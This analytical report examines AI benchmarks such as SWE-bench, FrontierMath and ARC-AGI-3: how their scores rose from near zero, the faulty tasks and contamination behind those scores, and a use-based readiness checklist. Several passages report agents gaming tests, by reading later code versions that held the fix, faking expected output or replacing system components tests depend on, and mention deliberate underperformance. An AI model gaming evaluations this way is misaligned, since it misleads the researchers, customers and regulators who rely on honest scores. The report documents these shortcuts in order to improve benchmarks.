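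With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected models to need many more actions than people even at that stage. The squared penalty therefore has little effect on the best models' scores, though it still lowers the scores of models that get through levels by trial and error.

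The model's 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

The benchmark also still separates weaker models from stronger ones. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, the previous benchmark in the series, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

ARC Prize doesn't regard a top score as proof of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It said this at launch and again when GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result, unlike in much of ordinary life. An AI could therefore do well on them and still fail to be general in ways they don't test. But ARC Prize also treated early failures as evidence that AGI had not arrived,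 and that inference depends on the harness, the software through which a model plays. A model that fails because the harness deletes its reasoning after every move may still be able to learn the game.

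## What became of benchmarks that started near zero

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to almost 100% in about six months. Scores on other benchmarks that started near zero rose more slowly, and some are still near zero. When people checked the tasks closely, they usually found faults.

| Benchmark | Launch | Best early score | Later score | Main faults found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | October 2023 | 1.96% | 95.5% on the reduced set, June 2026 | Tests that reject correct solutions; answers in training data |
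| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | November 2024 | Under 2% | About 87% on the corrected version, June 2026 | Errors in 128 of 300 problems |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | July 2025 | 6.25% | 97.6% on the corrected version, September 2026 | Errors in 19 of 50 problems |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | None from a comparable model | 98.5%, September 2026 | Signs that models had trained on similar tasks |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Early 2025 | 24% (best competition entry, November 2025) | 95.0%, September 2026 | The same, and possibly ambiguous tasks |
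| Humanity's Last Exam | Early 2025 | 9.1% | 61.4%, late 2026 | Disputed answers (15.4% by its makers' estimate) |
| River Crossing with six or more pairs | June 2025 | 0% | Withdrawn | The puzzles have no solution |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% | 99.9%, September 2026 | A harness that deleted the models' reasoning |
| ProgramBench | May 2026 | 0% | At least 7.0%, 2026 | At least one program with apparently hidden features |
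| FrontierMath Erdős | September 2026 | 3% | None yet | None reported |

The table is a biased sample because benchmarks that developers ignored have no later scores. For example, John Yang told Snorkel AI that he still likes CodeClash, an earlier benchmark of his in which the models' programs compete against each other, but that fewer people have adopted it than ProgramBench. Nobody knows how many other benchmarks started near zero and were never run again. The tests in the table that are still near zero are less than a year old, so they can't show whether a sound benchmark could stay there for long.

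### SWE-bench

Yang and a colleague sketched the idea for SWE-bench in one day in June 2023. They then spent three or four months trying to make the tests give the same results on different computers, and only partly succeeded. *SWE-bench* (2023) presented 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them, or about 45. Some people told Yang they didn't know whether models would ever do such work.

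Many of the tasks in SWE-bench were unfair. Some tests rejected correct solutions, some descriptions were ambiguous although the tests accepted only one reading, and some tests passed or failed depending on the computer's set-up. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three checking each one. It kept 500 and released them in August 2024 with *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*.

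These faults explain little of the low launch score. The engineers kept about 29% of the tasks they reviewed. Even if every task they rejected had been impossible, and the whole benchmark had the same share of impossible tasks, Claude 2 would have solved only about 7% of the possible ones. People were right that the models of 2023 could not do this work, even though the tests had the faults others complained about.

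Scores on SWE-bench Verified then climbed quickly. Agentpedia, which reproduces the results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), lists 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5. The last two models came out in June 2026.

By then OpenAI had abandoned the benchmark. In February it published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), which gives two reasons. The first is that many tests were still faulty despite the earlier review. In one task, the tests load a function called get_annotation, a name the description doesn't mention. The tests checked features outside the description in 18.8% of the 138 tasks OpenAI audited. One such task came from a code change that fixed three problems, but the description covers only one. Models often fixed that one correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

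OpenAI's second reason was contamination, meaning that models had seen the tasks or their solutions in training. Its engineers used GPT-5 to question three other models for up to 15 turns per task to test what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the task description for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of these, the tests require a parameter that the description doesn't explicitly mention, and the model's reasoning shows that it had learned about the parameter from a later version of the software.

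The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's article, so it was reasonable to ask whether scores could go much higher. The audit had found about 82 faulty tasks. If no model could pass those, the highest achievable score would be about 84%. But four months later Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0%, so it passed about 475 tasks, including at least 57 of the 82 faulty ones.

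Memorisation could explain this, but so could good guesses about what the tests require, or an audit that was too strict. The same model's score on SWE-bench Pro suggests that memorisation isn't the whole explanation. OpenAI had found much less contamination in that benchmark, and no model could recite a complete fix. The model still scored 80.0%, although OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. It must therefore have passed some of the broken tasks, which means they aren't always impossible.

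Agents also sometimes cheated on SWE-bench by looking at later versions of a project, which already contained the fix. Yang credits the coding team at FAIR, Meta's AI research lab, with discovering this, and says others hadn't reported it because they hadn't noticed it. The leaderboard now requires developers to submit records of their runs.

### FrontierMath

Mathematicians wrote FrontierMath's problems to have answers that are hard to guess, such as very large numbers. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. When Epoch AI released the benchmark in November 2024, each of the six models it tested solved less than 2% of the problems.

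Almost everyone on Earth would score about 0%, even with a full day for each problem, as the AI researcher Matthew Barnett pointed out in a comment quoted in Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026). This result therefore can't show that the models "lacked the ability to reason", although Live Science's *AI outsmarted 30 of the world's top mathematicians at secret meeting* later wrote that it did.

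People also read too much into the first high score. OpenAI announced in December 2024 that o3 had scored about 25% on FrontierMath. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* recalls that its author was "really freaked out" and that the benchmark's lead mathematician expected o3 to easily win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A smaller model, o3-mini, then got close to that score when it could use Python, and the author concluded that they had overreacted.

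#### Tier 4 before the correction

Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems, to FrontierMath in July 2025, and keeps 48 of the problems private. The best model on launch day, o4-mini, scored 6.25% (3 of 48), according to the Manifold prediction market *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Wolf (2025) reported in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* that most of the leading models scored 0%.

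GPT-5 Pro then raised the record to 13% in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.2 Pro later solved 15 problems, or 31%, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%.

OpenAI had funded the benchmark and could see 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions. If this access had helped its models, they should have done better on those 28 problems than on the other 20. GPT-5.2 Pro did worse on them, solving 5 of the 28 and 10 of the 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a similar result for GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of the first group and 55% of the second. The groups are small, and the difference for GPT-5.4 Pro is not statistically significant, but neither result suggests that the access helped. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42%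 of the others, but that difference isn't significant either.

#### What the correction changed

When Epoch AI first released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems had errors. In May 2026 it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Mathematicians' answer keys are hard to check by hand, and by then models had become good enough to help. The following month Epoch AI released a second version, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), it corrected 12 of the 50 problems in Tier 4 and removed 7. In Tiers 1–3, it corrected 123 of the 300 problems and removed 5.

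Some of these errors had caused models to lose points for correct answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a Tier 4 problem on which the scoring program had rejected correct answers from GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2. Epoch AI had fixed that error in January. In another case, a public problem contained a mistake, and several models had solved it correctly as written, but their answer didn't match the key.

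All models scored higher on the new version, but their ranking stayed similar. Digital Applied, a consultancy, reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 35.4% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* puts the new score at about 75%.

The corrections probably explain most of that rise. A score of 35.4% means 17 of 48 problems solved. If all 19 faulty problems were private and GPT-5.5 failed every one, it solved 17 of the 29 sound problems, or 59%. If it did equally well on the 12 corrected problems, it would score 59% on the new version, a gain of about 23 points. If it solved all 12, it would have 29 of 41, or 71%, a gain of about 35 points. The rest of the 37-point rise could come from differences between runs, since the new score has an error margin of about 7 points.

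The same correction makes little difference to the launch result. If o4-mini's three successes were all on the 29 sound problems, it solved about 10% of them instead of 6.25%. Most of the rise from there to 97.6%, which GPT-6 Astra scored in September 2026, therefore came from better models. (On a set of 41 private problems, 97.6% means that the model missed one.)

Faulty tasks distort mid-range scores far more than scores near zero. If 40% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible, a model that scores 3% solves 5% of the possible ones, and a model that scores 45% solves 75% of them. The exceptions are tests in which nearly every task is faulty, such as the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, and tests whose makers removed the tasks that models could solve.

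#### How the faults misled forecasters

*Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (Epoch AI, October 2025) reports 32 runs of GPT-5 on Tiers 1–3 of the benchmark. The model solved 29% of the private problems on the first run and 46% on at least one of the 32. Each doubling of the number of runs added fewer newly solved problems than the one before. All the models Epoch AI had tested had together solved 57%, and it guessed that more runs would not raise this above 70%. Allowing for errors in up to 10% of the problems, it concluded that about 20% were probably too hard for the models.

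The correction found no error in about 57% of the problems in Tiers 1–3, the same share that models had solved at least once. These can't be exactly the same problems, since a problem with an error can still be solvable, but many of the problems that looked too hard in 2025 may have been wrong. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 was scoring 87% on the corrected set in a single run.

Forecasters had the same difficulty with Tier 4. In May 2026, traders on Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave a 4% chance that the best score would reach 90% by the end of the year. The highest possible score on the old version was about 60% if models couldn't solve any of the faulty problems, so the traders were right to doubt that anyone would reach 90% on it. But the market's rules allowed for an updated version, and GPT-6 Astra passed 90% on it within four months.

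### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

François Chollet released ARC-AGI-1 in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with a rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and gets two attempts at applying it to a new grid. Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but harder tasks.

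*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. Commercial models did better, partly because of their harnesses. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% by itself and 54% in a harness from the company Poetiq that repeatedly checks and improves the answer. The harness raised the cost per task from $0.81 to $31. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2.

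As with ARC-AGI-3, a human score of 100% on ARC-AGI-2 means only that at least two people solved each task. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that, of the 9 or 10 people who tried each task in the leaderboard set, an average of about 4.8 solved it, so the average person scored about 53% or lower. By that measure, models that scored 54% had caught up with the average person, though the leaderboard still showed them 46 points below the human score.

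The post's author suspected that some tasks have two or three equally good answers, and predicted that no model would score above 95%. GPT-6 Astra has now scored 95.0%. This suggests that few of the tasks are unfair, unless the model had learned the designers' usual preferences from similar tasks.

Chollet and colleagues found signs that models had learned a great deal about the benchmark. ARC Prize presents the grids as numbers and never mentions colours or ARC-AGI in its prompt. But while reasoning about a task, Gemini 3 Deep Think called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses for those numbers. As far as anyone knows, the private tasks had not leaked, but they resemble the public tasks closely enough that training on the public ones can help. Chollet and colleagues believe this has inflated scores on both benchmarks, though they can't tell by how much or whether developers did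 it on purpose.

ARC-AGI-3 then changed the format completely, and the leading models were back below 1%. The new games also needed memory and exploration, and the official harness made them harder, so we can infer little from the size of the drop about how much of the models' earlier progress in solving unfamiliar problems was real.

### What a fast rise shows

The early sceptics who said AI would never be able to do the tasks on SWE-bench and FrontierMath were wrong, because models have since done them without cheating. People who suspected faults in the tests have been right much more often.

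A high score still doesn't show that a benchmark measures the ability it is named for. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) attribute saturation both to more capable models and to the likelihood that many benchmarks ended up in training data. How much each contributed differs between benchmarks, and other evidence is needed to determine it.

The evidence that scores reflect more than memory is fairly good for FrontierMath. On Tier 4, two of OpenAI's models did at least as well on the problems that the company couldn't see as on those it could. GPT-6 Astra has also helped to prove results about prime numbers that were new, so it could not have memorised them. On SWE-bench Verified, models did somewhat worse when researchers disguised the projects, so memory accounted for some of their success but not most of it. The evidence is weakest for ARC-AGI-2, because nobody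 has measured how much training on similar tasks helped.

Even a real ability may not extend far beyond the benchmark. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) contains 68 unsolved problems selected from those posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra, which had scored 97.6% on Tier 4 by missing only one problem, solved 2 of the 68, or 3%, though even that is remarkable for problems that no one had solved.

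Models may also be weak at learning from experience. In July 2026 Epoch AI introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complicated board game to test whether models improve at a task with repeated attempts, and reported that the models struggled.

### Benchmarks that started in the middle

Several benchmarks released in 2026 never had a score near zero. MirrorCode's best score was 56% soon after its release. In June, Castelvecchi reported in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that the best model solved six of the ten new mathematics problems in First Proof. With so few problems, that result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 31% to 83%.

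OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra include several other tests of agents with middling scores. Two belong to the Terminal-Bench series, and OpenAI lists Agents' Last Exam and OSWorld 2.0 as tests of how well models use computers. The table compares three models on these and on two nearly saturated benchmarks:

| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
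| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 64.6% | 30.0% | 22.4% | 42.2 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 52.6% | 37.3% | 20.6 points |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6% | 70.2% | 65.7% | 6.9 points |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% | 55.5% | 53.6% | 5.7 points |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 95.0% | 90.4% | 92.5% | 4.6 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 96.0% | 93.7% | 94.6% | 2.3 points |

The benchmarks with middling scores separate the models more, as item response theory predicts, but sometimes only slightly. The gap between models on Agents' Last Exam is only about a point wider than on ARC-AGI-2. A score near 50% leaves room for models to differ, but models with similar abilities in that field will score about the same. On OSWorld 2.0, the time taken is more informative than the score, since GPT-6 Astra needed about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol about 75. OpenAI chose which benchmarks to report, so the table may leave out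 others on which its model did less well.

Starting near zero has not reliably made benchmarks last longer, even though the usual objection to a middling launch score is that models will soon saturate the benchmark. HLF Foundation's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* observes that new benchmarks are less and less likely to last even a year. SWE-bench went from 2% to 95% in 32 months, with a change to an easier and fairer set of tasks partway through. FrontierMath's Tier 4 started higher, at 6.25%, and took 14 months to saturate. ARC-AGI-3 started lowest of the three, at 0.5%, and lasted only about six months.

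According to the formula from item response theory, raising a score from 2% to 50% takes the same gain in ability as raising it from 50% to 98%. As a rough estimate, then, a benchmark that starts at 2% should last twice as long as a similar one that starts at 50%, if models improve at a steady rate. For much of the extra time, though, its scores will be too low to separate the models well.

Benchmark makers can also start with a test on which models get middling scores and release harder versions as models improve, as Terminal-Bench has done. They then get useful scores from the first day and can repair faulty tasks with each version. But a score of 58% on version 4.0 can't be compared directly with a score on an earlier version unless someone runs the same models on both.

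## When a benchmark is ready, and for which use

At launch, ProgramBench could help a developer find out why its model stopped work too early, but a customer couldn't rely on it to choose which model to buy. People who argue over whether such a benchmark is ready often have different uses in mind, and evidence that is good enough for one use can be far too weak for another.

### Compass and certificate

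In *Compass and certificate*, the Stanford researcher Sanmi Koyejo describes two ways to use a score. A score used as a compass shows whether a model is improving or which of two models is ahead, while one used as a certificate shows that a model is good enough to trust with a particular job. Koyejo draws on an older distinction between formative evaluation, which helps people improve something while they are making it, and summative evaluation, which judges the finished product.

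A benchmark can be useful for picking the best model even when its scores are far too high to predict accuracy on new data. Koyejo's main example is ImageNet, a collection of photographs that models have to label. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built a new set of test photographs. The models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their order stayed almost the same. Koyejo warns that the order can change too, for instance if some developers train their models for the test more than others do.

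*More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) found a similar split among people who work with AI models. The study interviewed 19 people in the United States: eight in research, eight in product development or investment, and three in policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models. For the researchers, a higher score was often enough by itself, and one said a paper whose method doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published. Most of the people in product and policy wanted further evidence before making an important decision. One software developer had "never seen someone launch or not launch" because of a benchmark.

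The interviewees acted on bad scores more often than on good ones. If a new version of a model suddenly scored worse, the team looked for a mistake or even ended the project, but a good score was rarely enough to decide anything. A benchmark on which every model scores zero can't show such a drop, because a worse version would also score zero.

The sample is small, and few of the interviewees had decided against using benchmarks. Koyejo was also one of the study's authors, so his essay and the interviews aren't independent. But there is a good reason for the split. As Koyejo points out, a research team that misreads a score wastes its own time and computing power, but when a company releases a model too early, its users suffer the consequences. The company can at least try the model with a few customers first. A regulator often can't run a trial like that, and companies will work towards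 whatever score a rule requires. Koyejo thinks nobody really knows yet how to build a benchmark that could certify general-purpose AI.

### Four uses of a score

A developer trying to improve one model and a website comparing twenty both use a benchmark as a compass, but they need different things from it, so a checklist needs finer categories than Koyejo's two. Four common uses are setting a research target, ranking models, supporting a claim about an ability, and deciding on deployment or regulation.

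A research team trying to raise a model's score on a benchmark compares versions of that model in the same harness. Faulty tasks do little harm, because they usually lower every version's score by the same amount. But the score has to rise when the model improves, so the team needs some tasks that the model is close to solving, or partial credit.

To rank models from different companies, testers need scores that are spread out and conditions that don't favour one company. A few faulty tasks are again a minor problem if they affect all the models equally. The harness can be a bigger problem, and on ARC-AGI-3, switching it changed which model came first.

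Faulty tasks matter much more for a claim such as "AI models can't rebuild a program from scratch", because a model's failure on an impossible task looks like a lack of ability. Shortcuts can undermine the opposite claim, that models can do something. For both kinds of claim, the tasks also have to represent the ability in question.

Using a benchmark to make decisions about deployment or regulation adds a threshold, and mistakes have real consequences. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues) points out that the EU's AI Act relies on benchmarks in several places, including to help determine whether a general-purpose model is capable enough to pose a systemic risk. A near-zero score on such a test would be an argument for lighter obligations. A regulator would therefore need to know that the model couldn't have done much better in another harness, and that nobody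 had made it underperform on purpose.

Eriksson and colleagues at the European Commission reviewed about 110 studies and urge policymakers to use benchmarks with caution. They deliberately collected studies that criticise benchmarks, so their review shows what can go wrong but not how often.

### What the published criteria cover

Reuel, Hardy and colleagues published the broadest of the main lists of criteria in *BetterBench* (2024). They interviewed more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers, and divided a benchmark's life into five stages: design, implementation, documentation, maintenance and retirement. They wrote 46 criteria for the first four stages and scored 24 benchmarks on each criterion, from 0 to 15 points.

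The benchmarks did best on design, with an average of 10.7 points, and worst on implementation, with 6.1. Seventeen of the 24 had no easy-to-run script for reproducing their published results. For fourteen, the results came from a single run of each model, with no estimate of uncertainty. MMLU came last with 5.5 points, while GPQA got 11.0, yet developers reported scores on both without mentioning the difference in quality.

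The scoring gives every criterion the same weight, so listing a contact person counts as much as defining the ability being tested. Reuel and colleagues didn't assess whether each benchmark measures what it is meant to, because that would take experts in every field. They describe their checklist as a minimum standard. A benchmark could score well on the checklist and still have many wrong answers in its answer key.

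*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) focuses on whether benchmarks measure what their makers say they do. Of 46,114 conference papers, 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Only 53.4% of these papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review covers leading academic conferences, so it misses many benchmarks that companies publish themselves.

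It ends with eight recommendations for benchmark makers:

1. Define what the benchmark measures.
2. Keep unrelated skills from affecting the score.
3. Choose tasks that represent the whole range.
4. Explain the limitations of any reused data.
5. Prepare for the tasks to end up in training data.
6. Use statistics to compare models.
7. Analyse the models' errors.
8. Justify why the benchmark is a valid measure.

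The seventh item on Bean and colleagues' list, analysing models' errors, is the most useful for a benchmark that models fail. If most of the errors show a lack of the intended ability, the benchmark is probably measuring the right thing. Otherwise, the makers may need to change the tasks. Bean and colleagues apply their list to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and note that its makers published no error analysis. Other researchers later sorted models' mistakes on it by type, which helped to improve later models.

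The guidance for Terminal-Bench covers individual tasks in more detail. Ivan Bercovich has reviewed tasks for the benchmark since August 2025. In *What Makes a Good Terminal Bench Task*, he writes that when a capable model fails, "the failure should teach us something about the model". He dislikes what he calls clerical difficulty, such as when a model solves the problem but fails because it put a dollar sign in front of an amount.

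In his favourite task, an agent has to install Windows XP on a simulated computer. The instructions are short, but the agent must prepare an installation disc with the answer to every setup question, because one missing answer stops the installation. An agent that fails does so because it couldn't plan or carry out the installation, not because of a fussy output format.

*What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026) recommends running agents in batches of five and looking for what their failures have in common. In one case, GPT-5 got stuck in the text editor nano because it couldn't work out how to use it. That failure reveals a weakness in the model, but perhaps not in the skill the task was meant to test. Benchmark makers therefore need to record what caused each failure, as well as whether it was fair.

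Bercovich is just as concerned about undeserved passes. He helped audit five public benchmarks for agents that work through a command line, and found that agents could pass more than 15% of the tasks by cheating. Some exploits faked the expected output, and others replaced parts of the system that the tests relied on.

### Where the criteria conflict

The published advice differs most on how hard a benchmark should be. In 2022 Dan Hendrycks, who helped create MMLU, and Thomas Woodside drafted the Center for AI Safety's guide to designing benchmarks. They recommended that scores be low at launch and that makers remove whatever models could already do, because researchers who see a score of 90% assume that little is left to improve. But they also wanted makers to test a simple method and a better one, to show that progress was possible. If every method scores zero, makers need a partial score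 to show this.

Removing the solved parts also conflicts with Bean and colleagues' recommendation to represent the whole range of tasks. A policy researcher interviewed by Hardy and colleagues wanted a wide range of difficulty so that the benchmark would distinguish between models now and not saturate soon. The rules for Terminal-Bench's third version, by contrast, exclude any task that an average undergraduate could solve in under a few days.

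Whether a benchmark should include easy tasks depends on its use. Terminal-Bench mainly compares the leading models, and tasks that they all pass would add to the cost without distinguishing them. Someone who wants to claim that models can or can't do software engineering needs the easy tasks too, because they are part of the job.

There is also disagreement about whether a benchmark needs a human baseline. Reuel and colleagues list one among their criteria. Bean and colleagues found that 32.4% of papers compared models with people, but none of their eight recommendations requires such a comparison. Terminal-Bench's rules start from what human experts find hard, though Bercovich warns that this can mislead. A model can search a million lines of logs in seconds but get stuck in a simple interactive program.

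Ranking models doesn't require a human baseline, but comparing models with people does, and so do many practical decisions. An engineer told Hardy and colleagues that a score of 70% to 80% on a legal benchmark is hard to interpret on its own, but would be very good if people scored 60%.

Hendrycks and Woodside's advice on benchmark size is less practical now. They wanted a benchmark to detect an improvement of 1%, which usually takes at least a few thousand test examples. That was affordable when most tasks were short questions. At launch prices, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 3,000 ProgramBench tasks would cost about $81,000. Makers of agent benchmarks now often use a few hundred tasks or fewer, so they can detect only larger differences.

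They also advised against frequent updates, because scores should stay comparable over time. Reuel and colleagues instead suggest labelling small corrections and releasing large ones as a new version. FrontierMath is a good argument for making corrections, since 42% of its problems had errors. But if a rule depends on the score, a correction can change which models the rule covers. Suppose a regulation had applied to any model that scored above 50% on FrontierMath's Tier 4. GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on the original version and more than 70% on the corrected one, so the regulation would have started to apply to it even though the model hadn't changed.

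### A checklist ordered by use

The table combines these criteria with the problems raised in the disputes over ProgramBench, ARC-AGI-3 and older benchmarks. The items are listed in the order they become essential. A ranking needs the first four, a claim about an ability needs the first seven, and a decision on deployment or regulation needs all eight. The last column describes what benchmark makers can do while every model still fails.

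| Item | Essential from | What makers can do before any model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A scoring rule that shows partial progress | Research target | Report the share of checks passed or levels completed |
| 2. A reading of failed runs | Research target | Sort failures by cause |
| 3. A disclosed harness and budget | Ranking | Publish the prompt, tools and limits, and what the model can remember |
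| 4. Enough tasks | Ranking | Report the number of tasks and the margin of error |
| 5. Evidence that each task can be done | Claim about an ability | Supply a reference solution, or have a person do the task |
| 6. An audited error rate | Claim about an ability | Have outside experts check a random sample |
| 7. A search for shortcuts | Claim about an ability | Tell agents to cheat, and test programs that ignore the task |
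| 8. A plan for corrections | Deployment or regulation | Number the versions, and say who decides on changes |

Benchmark makers can work on all eight items before any model passes, so a near-zero score is no excuse for skipping them. It also isn't evidence that the makers have skipped them.

Some items are harder to complete while models score near zero. Makers can count their tasks, but they can't know how well the tasks separate models until some models begin to pass. A search for shortcuts finds only the tricks that the searchers or their agents think of, so someone has to check again when the first real passes come in. Auditing the answer key is also harder. Epoch AI used models' correct answers to find mistakes in FrontierMath's key, but nobody can do that until models start answering correctly.

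Failed runs can provide some of the evidence for item 5. Bean and colleagues praise a study by Phuong and colleagues, who repeated their tests many times and found that the best results came from answers the model rarely gave. The model could therefore do the tasks, though it would probably fail them in a single attempt.

For item 6, the sample has to be drawn at random from all the tasks, not just those that models failed. If experts check 60 randomly chosen tasks and find no faults, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all the tasks are faulty. That would be enough for many question sets. For a benchmark like ProgramBench, the experts would have to check every test for each sampled program, since one unfair test can make the whole task faulty.

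AI can help audit a benchmark but may miss faults. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, human reviewers found that 9.4% of the tasks had tests that checked too little, while a process built around AI agents found such tests in only 4.1%. These tests raise scores by letting wrong solutions pass, so they are easy to overlook when models seem to be failing the benchmark.

Besides these eight items, a regulator needs evidence that the score predicts how a model behaves in actual use. A benchmark can't provide this while every model scores zero, because identical scores can't predict which models will do well elsewhere.

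### ProgramBench, ARC-AGI-3 and SWE-bench Verified

The next table applies the list to ProgramBench and ARC-AGI-3 at launch, and to SWE-bench Verified today, when the best models score about 95% on it.

| Item | ProgramBench, May 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, March 2026 | SWE-bench Verified, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial progress | Yes: share of tests passed | Weak: most scores for completed levels are tiny | No, but this matters less near the top |
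| Failed runs | Statistics on how models worked | Published two months later | Yes, for 138 tasks |
| Harness and budget | Disclosed | Disclosed, but its effect on memory was untested | Varies by developer |
| Number of tasks | 200, with one run each | 55 hidden games | 500 |
| Tasks can be done | Yes for the original program, unproven for someone without its code | Yes: at least two people completed each game | Yes: the original fix passes |
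| Error rate | Makers' audit found no hidden features, but a critic found an apparent case | No overall rate; staff studied recordings of players who got stuck | At least 16% of tasks judged faulty |
| Shortcuts | Internet blocked, dummy programs tested | Random play tested, hidden games differ from public ones | Models have memorised some fixes |
| Corrections | Public tests let outsiders report faults | Scoring revised within a month | Large revision in 2024; OpenAI has since abandoned it |

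Both new benchmarks were built with some care. Yang and colleagues used a program to flag weak tests, and the AI agent that had written those tests then had to revise them. This check cut the average share of tests that a program could pass without doing anything useful from 18.5% to 3.7%.

ARC Prize tested its games with up to a million random moves. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, a random player was supposed to complete a level at most once in 10,000 attempts, though the designers tolerated lucky wins on the easy first levels. On the first level of one public game, a random player has a 1 in 355 chance of winning.

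ProgramBench hadn't shown that anyone could discover all the tested behaviour from outside the program. A programmer could have checked this by trying a few of its smallest programs. ARC Prize had tried other harnesses before launch, but hadn't reported how much lower models scored when its own harness deleted their private reasoning. It could have measured this by running one model on a few games, once with its private reasoning kept and once with it deleted.

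These are the uses that each benchmark was ready for:

| Use | ProgramBench at launch | ARC-AGI-3 at launch | SWE-bench Verified now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research target | Ready, with partial scores | Ready, if developers count completed levels | Ready for weaker models |
| Ranking | Rough groups only | Not ready | Not ready for the leading models |
| Claim about an ability | Only about these programs in this harness | Only about these games in this harness | Only about fixing bugs in well-known public projects |
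| Deployment or regulation | Not ready | Not ready | Not ready |

Every model scored zero on ProgramBench's headline measure, so it couldn't be used to rank them. The partial results separated the top three models from the other six but barely separated those three from one another, since first and third place differed by only about three almost-resolved tasks. Yang and colleagues ran each model only once per task, so a second run might have changed their order.

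The ranking on ARC-AGI-3 was even less reliable. The four models in the revised launch results scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. If a model completes the first level of a six-level game as efficiently as the human baseline, its overall score rises by 1/21 of 1/55, or about 0.09 percentage points. About five such levels would cover the gap between the first model and the last. Having at least six levels in each game didn't help much, because a model stuck on the first level never reaches the others.

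ARC-AGI-3 gave stronger evidence about an ability than ProgramBench did, because people had completed every task. It supported the claim that models using a particular harness failed at games people could complete. The later results with a better harness showed that this wasn't enough to conclude that the models couldn't learn new games. ProgramBench supported the narrower claim that none of nine models had fully rebuilt any of 200 programs in a single attempt of up to six hours.

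SWE-bench Verified does no better than the two new benchmarks, although its scores look much more impressive. The two best models are only two or three tasks apart, and memorised fixes could easily explain that gap. The benchmark can still help a team that is improving a small model with a score of, say, 40%. That score has room to rise, and versions built from the same base model have probably memorised much the same fixes.

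A company that wants to know whether a model can maintain the company's software would learn little from any of the three. The software developer who had never seen a launch depend on a benchmark result told Hardy and colleagues that to find the best model for a task, "you basically just need to test it for that task".

A benchmark can also become or stop being ready for a use without any change to its tasks. ARC-AGI-3 couldn't rank the leading models in March 2026, but by late July it could, because their scores had spread out. As of December, scores from the harness that keeps a model's reasoning no longer separate the best models, but scores from the standard harness still do.
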